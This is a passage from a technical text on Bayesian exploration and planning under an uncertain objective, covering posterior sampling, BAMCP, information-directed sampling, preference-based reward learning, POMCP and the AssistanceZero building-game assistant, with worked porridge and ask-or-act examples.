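An agent that is close to Bayes-optimal may never find the best policy. Kolter and Ng proved that any bonus shrinking faster than 1/√n can leave an agent with a suboptimal policy for an unlimited number of steps, with probability above 15 percent in the worst case. The same is true of the Bayes-optimal policy, because it stops exploring when the expected gain from exploring further no longer justifies the reward given up. Other algorithms use a bonus of β/√n, which after 100 tries is about ten times BEB's for the same β. They explore much more and have guarantees relative to the true best policy.

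A bonus based on visit counts ignores what the agent learns about one action by taking another. Sorg and colleagues instead base the bonus on how uncertain the belief is. For rewards, it is a constant times the standard deviation of r(x, a; θ) under the belief. If the robot learns a lot about pancakes by serving waffles, the bonus for pancakes falls too. In the porridge example, the standard deviation for pancakes is 0.27, so with a constant of 1 they score 0.48 + 0.27 = 0.75 and the robot tries them. If the person dislikes them, the score falls to 0.47 and the robot goes back to porridge permanently. A person who likes pancakes on 90 percent of mornings therefore has a 10 percent chance of disliking the first batch and never being served them again.

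### Acting on one sampled model

Posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling, needs no bonus. At the start of each episode, the agent does the following:

1. Draw one θ at random from the current belief.
2. Solve the MDP for that θ as if it were certainly true.
3. Follow the resulting policy until the episode ends.
4. Update the belief with everything observed.

Posterior sampling requires solving one MDP per episode, plus the computation needed to draw the sample. Many optimistic methods instead search a set of plausible models for the one with the highest value. *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?* (Osband and Van Roy, 2016) argues that optimistic methods face a tension between learning from little data and keeping the computation manageable.

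Within an episode, posterior sampling plans for a single objective, just as an agent with a point estimate does, but it selects each candidate objective with the probability the agent currently assigns to it. The belief therefore affects what the agent does over many episodes, even though no single plan takes it into account. An agent that plans for the most probable θ will choose the same θ every time unless new evidence arrives, and its own behaviour may prevent that. In the porridge example, posterior sampling serves pancakes on 30 percent of mornings at first. After one dislike, the probability that the person is a pancake lover falls to 5.8 percent, but the robot still tries pancakes about one morning in 17.

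Replacing the belief with one sample makes some decisions worse. Experimenting has no value on the last morning before the robot leaves, but posterior sampling still serves pancakes with probability 0.3 and loses 0.12 on average when it does. It also never takes an action that is a good compromise but not the best under any candidate, such as the safe action in the earlier ask-or-act example. Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, describe the method as neither Bayes-optimal nor a direct approximation of Bayes-optimal behaviour.

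It nevertheless has a strong guarantee on regret, measured against an agent that knows θ. Given everything the agent has seen, the true model and the sampled model have the same probability distribution. The best achievable value in the true model is therefore the same on average as the best achievable value in the sampled model. It follows that the expected regret in an episode equals

E[ value of the chosen policy in the sampled model − its value in the true model ].

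If this difference is large, the policy must visit states where the two models disagree, and the data the agent collects there corrects its belief. Osband and colleagues used this argument to bound the regret for any prior. Over K episodes of H steps, the bound grows as |X| √(|A| H³ K), ignoring logarithmic factors.

*Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (Goo and Hong, 2026) reduced the leading term to √(|X| |A| H³ K), which is ten times smaller for a problem with 100 states. No algorithm can do better in the worst case if rewards and transitions may differ between the steps of an episode. Earlier sharp bounds required priors in which different parts of the model were independent, but the new bound allows any correlations. This matters when the objective is unknown, because the rewards in different states all depend on the same θ. The theorem assumes exact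 sampling and exact planning.

In large problems, agents can approximate the samples with an ensemble. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that trains several neural networks on slightly altered copies of its data, each estimating the value of every action. The agent picks one network at random, follows its estimates for a fixed number of steps and then picks again. Most of the computation goes into training, and the agent does not have to solve an MDP for each sample because the networks already estimate the action values.

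### Searching over sampled models

Tree search keeps more of the belief, because it looks at how the agent would respond to what it learns. The best-known version is Bayes-adaptive Monte Carlo planning, or BAMCP, which Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*, introduced. Before each real action, it runs many simulations:

1. Draw one model from the current belief.
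2. Starting from the present situation, simulate a sequence of actions and observations in that model. At each point already in the tree, choose the action with the largest Q + c √(log N / Nₐ), where Q is its average return so far, N is the number of visits to that point, Nₐ is the number of times the search has tried the action there, and c is a constant.
3. On reaching a new point, add it to the tree and finish the simulation with a simple default policy.
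4. Use the total reward to update the average return of every action along the path.

The agent then takes the action with the highest average return.

The search uses the correct beliefs inside the tree without applying Bayes' rule there. For example, if 1,000 simulations start by serving pancakes, about 300 use a model in which the person likes pancakes on 90 percent of mornings, and 270 of those lead to a like. The other 700 use the less favourable model, and 210 lead to a like. So among the 480 simulations that continue after a like, 56 percent use the favourable model, which is the probability that Bayes' rule gives. *Bayes Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search for Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that this works because the search chooses actions independently of which model it has drawn. If it chose pancakes only when it had drawn the favourable model, the proportions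 would be wrong.

BAMCP chooses each action by running simulations instead of solving an MDP. The computation per action is the number of simulations times their length, which can be more than solving a small MDP takes but does not depend directly on the number of states. Guez and colleagues ran it on an infinite grid, where solving even one sampled MDP in full is impossible. They also sampled only the parts of each model that a simulation needed, which made the search 35 times faster in a maze with 264 states. In that maze, with at most 1.5 seconds of planning per step, BAMCP collected a total reward of 965, compared with 185 for BEB.

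With unlimited simulations, BAMCP's estimates converge to the Bayes-optimal values, up to a chosen precision. There is no useful bound on how many simulations this takes, and the search can miss a good plan for a long time if the plan begins with actions that look bad. When Guez and colleagues compared BAMCP with Gittins indices on simple bandits, convergence was slow when the two best actions had almost the same value, where a mistake does little harm. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) reports a more serious failure on a benchmark with two loops of states, where BAMCP did well with loops of length four but no better than a simple model-free learner once the loops were long enough.

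### When the uncertainty runs out

A Bayes-adaptive problem becomes an ordinary MDP once the agent knows θ. Arumugam and Singh (2022) use this to measure how hard a problem is in *Planning to the Information Horizon of BAMDPs via Epistemic State Abstraction*. They define the information horizon *I* as the first step by which the agent is certain of θ, whatever its policy and observations. The planner can solve one MDP for each candidate θ in advance, use those values from step *I* onward, and work backwards through the hyperstates only for the earlier steps.

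With B possible beliefs and H steps in total, this reduces the number of operations from about |Θ| |X|² |A| B H to

|Θ| |X|² |A| (B × I + H − I).

For a problem with three candidate objectives, 100 states, four actions, 1,000 steps and 5,151 possible beliefs (probabilities in whole percentages), ordinary planning takes about 6.2 × 10¹¹ operations. If the information horizon is ten steps, planning takes about 6.3 × 10⁹, roughly a hundredth as many.

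However, the information horizon is infinite if even one policy never resolves the agent's uncertainty. For example, a robot that serves porridge every morning never learns about pancakes. The horizon is also infinite if the evidence comes from a person who sometimes makes mistakes, because such evidence may bring the probability of a candidate close to 1 but never to 1.

Arumugam and Singh propose epistemic state abstraction, which replaces the continuous space of beliefs with a finite set. Every belief must lie within distance δ of some member of the set, and the set must include certainty about each candidate. The planner rounds each belief to the nearest member, so an agent that is almost certain counts as certain, and the information horizon may become finite. If δ is too large, though, the agent will settle on an answer too early.

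With rewards between 0 and 1, the bound on the loss at the first step is 4δ(H − 1)H², where H is the number of steps. For ten steps this is 3,600δ, so guaranteeing a loss of at most 1 out of a possible 10 requires δ to be at most 1/3,600. With three candidates, a set of beliefs that fine has about two million members, and the bound on planning time grows with the square of that number. The set grows exponentially with the number of candidates. Planning with coarser beliefs can therefore keep the loss within a known bound, but for most problems the guaranteed version still takes far too much computation.

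### Newer exploration rewards

Ma and Lee's EUBRL, from December 2025, returns to the mean MDP and changes how the reward and the bonus combine. Adding a bonus to an average reward works poorly when the average itself is unreliable. EUBRL instead uses

(1 − u) × average reward + u × E,

where E measures the uncertainty about that state and action, and u is E divided by its largest possible value. Suppose E is 0.8 out of a maximum of 1. If the average reward changes from 0.5 to 0.9 because of a chance observation, an additive bonus passes on the whole change of 0.4, while EUBRL passes on only 0.08. As the agent learns, u falls and the average reward counts for more.

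EUBRL still solves one MDP per update. Ma and Lee proved that, for a broad class of priors, its regret matches the best possible rate, up to logarithmic factors, once the agent has taken enough steps. With 100 states, four actions and γ = 0.95, this requires about 80 million steps. They also tested it on two standard small problems, with 500 runs of 1,000 steps each.

| Method | Average total reward, Chain | Average total reward, Loop |
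|---|---|---|
| Mean MDP | 3,078 | 233 |
| Posterior sampling | 3,158 | 377 |
| BEB | 3,430 | 386 |
| EUBRL | 3,473 | 395 |

The advantage over BEB is small here, but it was greater on larger problems with rare rewards. In a noisy version of DeepSea, a grid in which the agent must make a long series of correct moves to reach the main reward, EUBRL with a more exploratory prior solved the task in every run. Posterior sampling did badly on larger DeepSea grids. Ma and Lee think it drew new models too often and kept exploring when it had nearly found the answer.

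They also proved that EUBRL can fail forever if its prior is confidently wrong. In their example, an agent choosing between two arms is so sure about them at the start that it gets almost no reward for exploring, and it keeps picking the worse one.

### When the agent does not see its reward

All these methods normally assume the agent sees its rewards. Lu and colleagues make the reward a known function of the agent's actions and observations, such as a change in the score of a game. An agent that is unsure of its objective may have no such score, and may see only what a person does or how they answer questions.

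Suppose the person eats breakfast after the robot has left the room, and the robot can find out whether they liked it only by asking, which carries a small penalty. Schulze and Evans studied this kind of problem under the name active reinforcement learning. They point out that a robot using posterior sampling never asks, because it plans as if the sampled θ were true. Optimistic methods fail for the same reason.

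In the porridge example, posterior sampling would then serve pancakes on 30 percent of mornings indefinitely. It would earn 0.564 per morning, less than the 0.6 it could get by planning for the average objective. The identity behind its regret bound holds for any kind of evidence, but the rest of the proof assumes that the agent learns about the rewards of the actions it takes. If it doesn't, the sampled and true models can keep differing, and the regret can grow by the same amount every morning.

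Exploration bonuses go wrong in other ways. A bonus based on visits makes the robot serve pancakes until the count is high enough, after which it returns to porridge having learned nothing. A bonus based on uncertainty never shrinks, so the robot in the example serves pancakes every morning and earns 0.48. The guarantees for BEB, for Sorg and colleagues' method and for EUBRL all depend on repeated visits reducing the uncertainty. A designer could record the person's answers as part of the state, so that asking a question earns a bonus too. But a question about where the person would hide from aliens could then earn as large a bonus as one about breakfast, because the bonus measures uncertainty and not usefulness. (Information-directed sampling tries to do better by weighing regret against information about a chosen target.)

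The problem is less serious if evidence arrives whatever the robot does. If the person makes their own breakfast at weekends, a robot using posterior sampling can learn from that without asking. Its regret per morning then tends to zero, provided the evidence eventually distinguishes between all the candidate objectives for which different breakfasts are best.

The Bayes-adaptive equation still holds when the person's actions and answers replace the rewards in z. BAMCP's guarantee in the limit of infinitely many simulations also holds. The search adds up rewards under the θ it has drawn, but it branches only on what the agent would see. However, each simulation must also predict how the person would behave under that θ. With the Boltzmann model, this requires solving an MDP for each new θ, which makes the method much slower.

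The guarantee in the limit may also be of little use in practice. Schulze and Evans tested BAMCP on two arms that gave a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8, with a penalty of 0.5 each time the agent chose to see a reward. With 30 rounds to play, a Bayes-optimal agent would certainly choose to see the first few rewards. BAMCP almost never did, even with 200,000 simulations per action. Seeing a reward is worth the penalty only if the agent then uses the information well for many rounds, and the default policy that finished each simulation did not use it. The simulations therefore included the penalty but little of the benefit.

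Their improved version, BAMCP++, lets the default policy learn during each simulation. It was close to optimal on the same bandit when there were more than 15 rounds. On random problems with five states and three actions, it earned 60.2, compared with 55.7 for a simple rule that accepts a penalty to see the reward the first few times it tries each action. But in a problem with ten states and 250 steps in total, it earned 32.9 and the simple rule earned 42.9. Both methods kept settings tuned on the random problems, and BAMCP++ ran the same number of simulations per action as before, too few for the much larger search tree.

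## Information-directed sampling

An agent that cannot observe its own reward has to ask questions, and it should ask the ones that will help it choose better actions. Information-directed sampling weighs the immediate reward the agent gives up by taking an action against what it would learn from that action about which action is best. An agent using posterior sampling never asks questions, and a bonus for uncertainty can lead an agent to value questions irrelevant to its choices as highly as useful ones.

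### The information ratio

Russo and Van Roy (2017), in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, developed the method for an agent that faces the same choice many times while θ stays fixed. Let A* be the action with the highest expected reward under the true θ. The agent does not know A*, but its belief about θ gives each action a probability of being the best. From this belief the agent computes two numbers for every action a:

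- the expected regret Δ(a), which is the average amount by which the reward of A* exceeds the reward of a
- the information gain g(a), which is the average amount by which the entropy of A* will fall once the agent sees the result of a

The agent then finds the probabilities π(a) that minimize the information ratio

Ψ(π) = (Σ π(a) Δ(a))² / Σ π(a) g(a),

and draws its next action from them.

The gain measures information about A* rather than θ. Suppose a shop can display any selection of its products, and each time the customer picks their favourite from the display and rates it. Displaying everything is always best, so the shop has nothing to learn about A*. But an agent that valued information about θ for its own sake might hide the customer's favourite product to find out which one they like second best.

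The best probabilities for choosing actions never need to involve more than two actions, but sometimes they need two. Choosing at random prevents the agent from repeating an uninformative action forever. If it always took the same action when it had the same belief, and that action taught it nothing, its belief would never change and it would never try another action.

### A bound on the total regret

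By the definition of the ratio, the expected regret at step t is √Ψₜ × √gₜ. Adding up T steps and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

expected total regret ≤ √(Σ E[Ψₜ]) × √(Σ E[gₜ]).

Each gₜ is an expected fall in the entropy of A*. Entropy cannot drop below zero, so the gains cannot add up to more than the initial entropy H(A*). If the ratio never exceeds some number λ, then

expected total regret ≤ √(λ H(A*) T).

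The average regret per step therefore tends to zero. The rate depends on λ, which reflects how much one action reveals about the others. Russo and Van Roy show that when the agent sees its rewards and they vary by at most 1, λ is at most half the number of actions, or d/2 if the expected reward is a linear function of d unknown numbers. If every action reveals what all the others would have earned, λ is at most 1/2. Over 10,000 steps with 100 actions, each equally likely to be the best, total regret is at most about 1,517 in general, 339 in the linear case with five unknown numbers, and 152 when every action reveals what the others would have earned.

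Information-directed sampling minimizes the information ratio, so its ratio cannot be higher than that of posterior sampling. The proofs use this fact to apply any upper bound on posterior sampling's ratio to both methods. These general bounds therefore don't show that information-directed sampling is better, although it does perform better on particular problems.

### Informative actions that are never the best

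In one of Russo and Van Roy's examples, θ is a number from 1 to K, and all K values are equally likely. Among actions 1 to K, the one whose number equals θ earns 1 and the others earn 0. Action 0 earns 1/(2θ). This is at most 1/2, so action 0 is never the best action, but its reward reveals θ immediately.

Posterior sampling therefore never takes action 0. It tries the numbered actions one at a time, and with K = 100 it makes 49.5 wrong choices on average. The first try gains 0.08 bits of information, while action 0 gains 6.6 bits and has slightly lower expected regret (0.97 versus 0.99). Information-directed sampling takes action 0 once and then always chooses correctly, so its total regret is less than 1.

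Another approach, the knowledge gradient, values an observation by how much it would improve the next decision. It can overlook information that is useful only in combination with later observations. Suppose one of 1,024 items is valuable. In each round the agent can take a safe reward of 1/2, or divide one unit of effort equally among any set of items and earn the share that goes to the valuable one. Testing 512 items at once shows which half contains the valuable item, but the safe reward is still the best next choice, so the knowledge gradient gives the test no value. When the horizon is long, it checks the items one by one, which takes about 512 tests on average. Information-directed sampling halves the list with each test, so it needs ten tests.

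### Deciding whether to ask

Suppose the agent faces the earlier ask-or-act choice repeatedly with the same θ, never sees its rewards, and uses a whole round each time it asks. The best action always earns 10, so the regrets are as follows.

| Action | Expected reward | Expected regret | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| a2 | −2 | 12 | 0 |
| Safe action | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| Ask | −1 | 11 | 0.97 bits |

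Always asking has a ratio of 11²/0.97, or about 125. Tossing a coin between asking and the safe action lowers the expected regret to 9 but halves the information, so the ratio rises to 167. If the agent never asks, the ratio is infinite. The agent therefore asks, learns θ and has no regret afterwards. The first bound above is exact in this case, since √(121/0.97) × √0.97 = 11.

If the safe action were worth more, the agent might not ask immediately. Let s be the regret of the best uninformative action and c the regret of asking. The ratio is lowest when the agent asks with probability s/(c − s), or with certainty if this is more than 1. With a safe action worth 9.9, s is 0.1 and the agent asks with probability 0.9 percent per round, so it waits 109 rounds on average. It would also take 109 later rounds to make up for asking, because asking has 10.9 more regret than the safe action and then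 avoids 0.1 of regret per round. In the original example, one later round is more than enough to make up for asking.

But the rule assumes there will be later rounds. If only one decision remains, the agent still asks and earns −1, although the safe action would have earned 3. Russo and Van Roy designed the rule for long horizons and left for future work a version that explores less near the end. They tested a simplified form of the rule on ten actions with normally distributed rewards, against a knowledge-gradient planner that was given the number of rounds. Over ten rounds, the average regret was 9.8 for the information-directed method and 9.2 for the knowledge gradient. Over 2,000 rounds, it was 68.4 for the information-directed method and 80.0 for the knowledge gradient.

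The rule can also lead an agent to ask too many questions when the answers are unreliable. If asking is the only informative action, g multiplies every finite ratio by the same factor and so does not affect the choice. If the person answers correctly only 51 percent of the time, the agent asks about 480 times in a row on average before it does anything else, and is then only about 73 percent sure of θ. By then it has lost roughly 1,900 compared with taking the safe action, and would need more than a thousand further rounds to make up the difference.

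### Problems with unobserved rewards

Partial monitoring is learning theorists' term for problems in which actions and observations do not necessarily reveal the reward. In *Information Directed Sampling for Linear Partial Monitoring*, Kirschner, Lattimore and Krause (2020) studied the case in which the rewards and the average observations are both known linear functions of θ. Their version of the method needs no prior and instead uses an estimate of θ and a region around it that contains the true θ with high probability. It measures information gain with a formula that equals the mutual information when the belief is normally distributed.

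They proved that every such problem with finitely many actions falls into one of four groups. The table gives the regret that no method can avoid in the worst case over θ, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

| What the agent can find out | Regret after n steps | For a million steps |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing it needs, because only one action can ever be best | 0 | 0 |
| Which plausible action is best, by taking only plausible actions | √n | 1,000 |
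| Which plausible action is best, but only by taking actions that it may know are worse | n^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| Not enough to compare the plausible actions | n | 1,000,000 |

Information-directed sampling achieves the best possible rate in all four groups without tuning. An ask-or-act problem with noisy answers and a continuous range of possible θ belongs to the third group. If the agent asks m questions, it loses an amount proportional to m, and its estimates of the rewards have errors of about 1/√m. Acting on those estimates for n steps loses about n/√m. The total loss, m + n/√m, is smallest when m is proportional to n^(2/3), and it is then also proportional to n^(2/3).

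This framework also covers comparisons. In a dueling bandit, the agent picks two options and finds out which one is better. The regret grows as √n if the agent can compare any pair. The rate rises to n^(2/3) if it can only compare neighbouring options, where it may have to show the person options it already knows are poor.

### Computing the ratio

With finite sets of candidates, actions and observations, the agent first finds the best action for each θ. It then calculates how likely each observation is after each action, both overall and given each possible A*. An action's information gain is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between these two distributions, averaged over A*. With 1,000 candidates, 20 actions and 10 possible observations, computing the probabilities takes about 200,000 operations and comparing them takes about 4,000. Neither count depends on how many rounds remain. A forward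 search through five rounds would evaluate more than 3 × 10¹⁰ actions, averaging over the candidates each time.

For continuous beliefs, the agent has to compute integrals or estimate them from samples of θ. Russo and Van Roy timed their method on bandits with rewards of 0 or 1. With ten arms, each decision took 0.011 seconds, about 440 times as long as with posterior sampling. With 70 arms, it took 0.19 seconds, more than 6,000 times as long. Information-directed sampling had lower average regret over 1,000 rounds with ten arms, at 18.0 compared with 28.1 for posterior sampling.

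They also propose a simplification that replaces the information gain with a variance, which measures how much an action's expected reward changes depending on which action is best. The variance is easier to compute and performed almost as well in the same test, but it is suitable only when the agent sees its rewards. In the ask-or-act problem, asking always earns −1, so its variance is zero. The variance for a1 is 96, although taking a1 reveals nothing when rewards are hidden. An agent using this version would take a1 in every round and never ask.

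In linear partial monitoring, a straightforward implementation takes on the order of d|A|² operations per step, where d is the number of unknown quantities and |A| is the number of actions. |A| is squared because the agent estimates each action's regret by comparing it with every other action. Kirschner and colleagues also describe a variant that uses a rougher estimate of regret and finds the action with the lowest ratio in time proportional to |A|. With ten unknown quantities and 1,000 actions, d|A|² is ten million, while |A| is 1,000. Both methods require a list of the actions.

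### From single actions to policies

In an MDP, the agent chooses a whole policy for each episode, and there are far too many policies to list. With ten states, four actions and ten steps, there are 4¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰. Dynamic programming avoids listing them when the objective is a sum of rewards over the steps, but it does not apply directly to the information ratio, which is a squared sum divided by another sum.

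Hao and Lattimore (2022), in *Regret Bounds for Information-Directed Reinforcement Learning*, therefore replace the ratio with

expected reward + λ × information gain,

where λ is now a weight that the designer chooses. They studied agents that know the rewards but not the transition probabilities, and they took the whole environment as the target of learning. If the prior treats the transitions at different steps of an episode as independent, the information gain also splits into a sum over steps. The agent can then solve a single mean MDP with the reward

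r′(x, a) = r(x, a) + λ × (average divergence of the possible transition probabilities from their mean).

This takes about as much computation as the exploration bonuses described earlier. With the right λ, the regret bound is only √1.5 times the bound for the original ratio, or about 22 percent higher.

The independence condition is a problem for an agent that is uncertain about its objective, because the same θ determines the rewards at every step. Suppose the agent can ask a perfectly reliable person about θ twice in one episode. It gains 0.97 bits from the first answer and nothing from the second, but a bonus for asking counts 0.97 bits both times. To correct the double counting, the planner must track how the agent's belief changes during the episode, which brings back the planning problem that the bonus was meant to avoid.

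Lu and colleagues tried computing a ratio separately at each step, so that the agent chooses among actions instead of policies. Hao and Lattimore note that this version has no guarantee on regret.

### Learning less than the whole answer

The agent can also waste effort on distinctions that hardly matter. Suppose a person wants either soup or a sandwich, with one of 1,000 seasonings. The right meal is worth 1, and the right seasoning adds 0.001. If all combinations are equally likely, asking about the seasoning gains about 10 bits of information about the best action, while asking about the meal gains 1 bit. Both questions take one round, so information-directed sampling asks about the seasoning first.

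A designer can correct this by choosing a coarser target. If the agent treats all seasonings as equivalent, asking about seasoning provides no information about the target, so the agent asks about the meal. It then loses at most 0.001 in each later round. It also has to consider only two dishes instead of 2,000, so the coarser target reduces both the information needed and the computation.

Hao and Lattimore divide the possible environments into groups such that the best policy for one member of a group earns almost as much in any other member. Learning which group the environment belongs to, instead of the exact environment, reduces the bound on regret by a factor of about √S, where S is the number of states, or about ten for 100 states. The saving in computation depends on knowing the groups in advance, because constructing them requires a grid search over environments, which they say is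 not computationally efficient. They also proved that posterior sampling has the same improved bound without constructing the groups.

### Choosing questions about rewards

An agent that learns a reward function by questioning an expert faces a slightly different problem. Questions use up the expert's time, but the agent can practise in a simulator without losing anything that matters. Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, designed a method for this case, called IDRL. It has no regret term and simply tries to find a good policy with as few questions as possible. For each question, the agent does the following:

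1. Draw several reward functions from the belief and find a good policy for each.
2. Among these policies, pick the two whose difference in total reward is most uncertain.
3. Ask the question whose answer is expected to reveal the most about that difference.

In the paper's illustration, a robot collects food for a person and can ask for ratings of four items. Both routes that might be best pass the cherry, and neither reaches the pear, so the robot asks only about the apple and the corn. A method that tries to learn all the rewards equally well would have it ask about all four.

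If the belief about rewards is a Gaussian process, in which the rewards of any set of states are jointly normal, the last two steps have exact formulas. A policy's total reward is linear in these rewards, so the difference between two policies' total rewards is also normal. The agent picks the pair of policies whose difference has the largest variance and the question that will leave that variance smallest.

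Lindner and colleagues tested this version on simulated robots that had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. After 20 questions, IDRL's policy for a swimming robot had a regret of 2.4, compared with 11.8 to 13.3 for the other methods. For a four-legged robot, IDRL's regret was 2.2, compared with 15 to 17.5. However, each IDRL run took about 40 hours, while the other methods took two or three. For the swimming robot, this meant nearly two extra hours of computation per question. When the agent computed its candidate policies only once, the time fell to about 20 hours and the regret rose to 7.6.

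A larger version used neural networks and 1,400 comparisons of short clips on eight standard control tasks. IDRL learned faster on average but did worse than random questions on a few tasks. It took about 80 hours on a graphics processor instead of 20. In all these tests, the answers came from a program that knew the true reward, so the results do not show how well the method handles human errors.

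After asking its questions, IDRL plans for the average reward function. By the mean-reward theorem, this is optimal as long as no more evidence will arrive. But the questions were useful only for the environment in which the agent learned. If the pear later comes within reach, the robot will know nothing about it. Lindner and colleagues suggest choosing questions for a range of environments instead.

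*Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Information-Directed Sampling* (Qi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applies the additive form to agents that learn only from comparisons. In each episode, the agent produces one trajectory with a fixed baseline policy and another with the policy that maximizes expected reward plus a weighted information term. A person then says which trajectory is better. The information term also includes the rewards along the trajectories, which the agent never sees, so it can overstate how much the agent will learn.

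The regret over T episodes of H steps grows as √(S |A| H⁴ T), ignoring logarithmic factors. With ten states, four actions and ten steps, it takes about 4,000 episodes, each with its own comparison, before this bound is lower than the total available reward. The proof also assumes that the belief eventually settles on the true environment. Comparing trajectories of equal length cannot reveal a constant added to every reward, so a prior that allows such a constant violates this assumption, even though the constant doesn't change the best policy. The same paper gives an approximate version that doesn't require constructing a coarser target and works with standard methods for training neural-network policies.

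*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) presents a method that avoids computing information gains over policies. The method explores by randomization, collects batches of trajectory pairs, and uses statistical experimental design to choose which pairs people compare. Several people can compare the pairs in a batch at the same time. In the paper's tests, the method needed few comparisons and was competitive with learning from observed rewards.

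### What still requires planning

Information-directed sampling replaces the search over future beliefs with two averages over the current belief. This is enough when the agent can ask its question immediately, but some information takes several steps to reach. Suppose the person is in the next room. Walking there yields no reward or information, so an agent that computes the ratio for single actions has no reason to go. Computing the ratio for whole policies gives it a reason, because walking and then asking gains 0.97 bits, but the agent then has to search over policies again.

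The method also takes the belief as given, though Russo and Van Roy expect samples from Markov chain Monte Carlo to be sufficient in some difficult cases. If the target is the best policy in an MDP, the agent must also find that policy for every sampled θ. With 10,000 samples, it must solve 10,000 MDPs before deciding whether to ask a question.

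## Planning with very large sets of goals

Most of the methods described so far process each candidate objective individually, at least when updating the belief. This is impossible in the Minecraft game of Laidlaw and colleagues, which has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A planner can handle that many by working with a sample of the goals, or by using a neural network trained to predict the parts of the goal that matter for the next action.

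### Searching with sampled goals

*Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs* (Silver and Veness, 2010) introduced POMCP, a sampling method that searches much as BAMCP, described earlier, does, but starts each simulation by drawing a hidden state instead of a model. For an assistant, a hidden state includes one possible goal. The nodes of the search tree are histories of actions and observations, which avoids computationally demanding belief updates, as *Scalable Planning and Learning for Multiagent POMDPs* (2014) points out. Each node also stores a list of the hidden states from the simulations that passed through it. After each real action and observation, the planner moves to the matching node, and that node's list becomes its new belief.

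The number of hidden states has little direct effect on how many simulations the planner needs. If returns lie between 0 and 1, the average of 10,000 of them has a standard error of at most 0.005, whether there are ten hidden states or 10⁵⁶. Silver and Veness tested POMCP on a version of Pac-Man with about 10⁵⁶ states, in which the player senses only part of the maze. Without hints from the designers, it averaged 260 points, compared with 130 for a planner that ran simulations without building a tree. In Battleship, which has about 10¹⁸ states, POMCP sank all the ships more than 50 shots sooner than random firing, although building a tree improved the result only slightly.

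Each observation in Battleship eliminates some of the sampled ship layouts. Simulating the game never produces new ones, because the ships stay where they are, just as a person's goal stays fixed. If half the samples survive each observation, a million different layouts shrink to about one after 20. Silver and Veness therefore created new samples by altering the survivors, for example by swapping two ships of different sizes. A designer has to invent suitable alterations for each new problem.

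POMCP handles large numbers of actions much less well. The Pac-Man game has four actions and Battleship has 100, but the Minecraft game has over 20,000. At each history, POMCP tries every action once before repeating any, so its first 20,000 simulations would give only one noisy result per action. It would need another 20,000 to try each next action once after just one of the possible replies. *POrTAL* (2025) adds that few simulations reach any reward in complex problems with long horizons. The coordinator's version of an assistance game has even more actions, so Malik and colleagues had to remove the human's decision rules from the search before POMCP became useful. In *Bayesian Optimized Monte Carlo Planning*, Mern, Yildiz and colleagues instead fit a statistical model of the actions' values and use it to select which actions to try.

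### Sharing control of a robot

Some assistance problems can be solved without a search tree. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017) studied people who steered a robot arm with a joystick while the robot added its own movements. In one task, the person wanted a particular bite of food from a plate, and the robot did not know which one.

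The robot used hindsight optimization, also called QMDP, so it only had to work out the cost of reaching each bite separately and average the results. Suppose two equally likely bites are each 5 centimetres from the fork, 4 ahead and 3 to either side. Moving 1 centimetre straight ahead brings the fork about 0.76 centimetres closer to both. Moving 1 centimetre towards one bite brings the fork 1 centimetre closer to that bite but only 0.18 closer to the other, an average of 0.59. The robot should therefore go straight ahead until it has a better idea of which bite the person wants.

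Javdani and colleagues simplified the calculation further by assuming that the person would stop steering and let the robot finish. This gave them a formula for the cost, so the robot could update its movements 50 times per second. QMDP's assumption that uncertainty about the goal will soon disappear does little harm here because the joystick continually supplies evidence. However, the robot has to infer the goal from the joystick alone, because if it also counted the arm's movements, it would treat its own help as evidence for the goal it already favoured.

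They compared this with a robot that waited to help until it was confident of a single goal. In the feeding task, that robot helped only 31 percent of the time and took 29 seconds on average to start. People finished faster and used the joystick less with hindsight optimization. They also preferred it for feeding, but not for a simpler grasping task. In a third task, where a person and a robot wrapped gifts together, completion times were mixed, because a robot that has settled on one goal can use faster motion planners.

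This works for a plate of food because the robot can compute a cost for every bite, but 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses are too many for it to compute a cost for each one.

### The Minecraft building game

Laidlaw and colleagues designed a game in which a person and an assistant build a house in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells. Each cell holds one of ten types of block, including air. Only the person can see the plan of the house, so the assistant has to learn it from what the person does. Both can move, place blocks and break them. The pair gains 1 point for each correct placement or removal and loses 1 for each incorrect one. An episode lasts up to 1,500 steps. The researchers took the houses from an earlier study in which people built whatever they liked, and kept some aside for testing.

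With a fixed human model, the problem is an assistance POMDP. The researchers first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that makes actions more likely if they tend to precede high rewards. The assistant trained with PPO easily learned to build houses it could see, but it was almost no help with hidden ones. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong, so it learned to build little or nothing. The shared reward also depended on the person's actions, which made it hard to tell whether the assistant had done anything useful.

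### How AssistanceZero searches

AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from choosing what to do. It extends AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at Go and chess by combining tree search with a neural network. The network reads the history h of the game and produces four outputs:

- a policy π(a | h), which gives a probability for each action the assistant could take
- a value, which estimates the total reward still to come
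- a goal prediction, which gives the probability of each block type in each cell of the finished house
- a human-action prediction, which gives the probability of each action the person could take next

AlphaZero needs to predict only the policy and the value, because the rules of chess determine the position after each move and who has won. In the building game, the next state also depends on the person, and the reward depends on the hidden plan.

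At each history in the tree, the search picks the assistant action with the largest

Q(h, a) + c π(a | h) √N(h) / (1 + N(h, a)),

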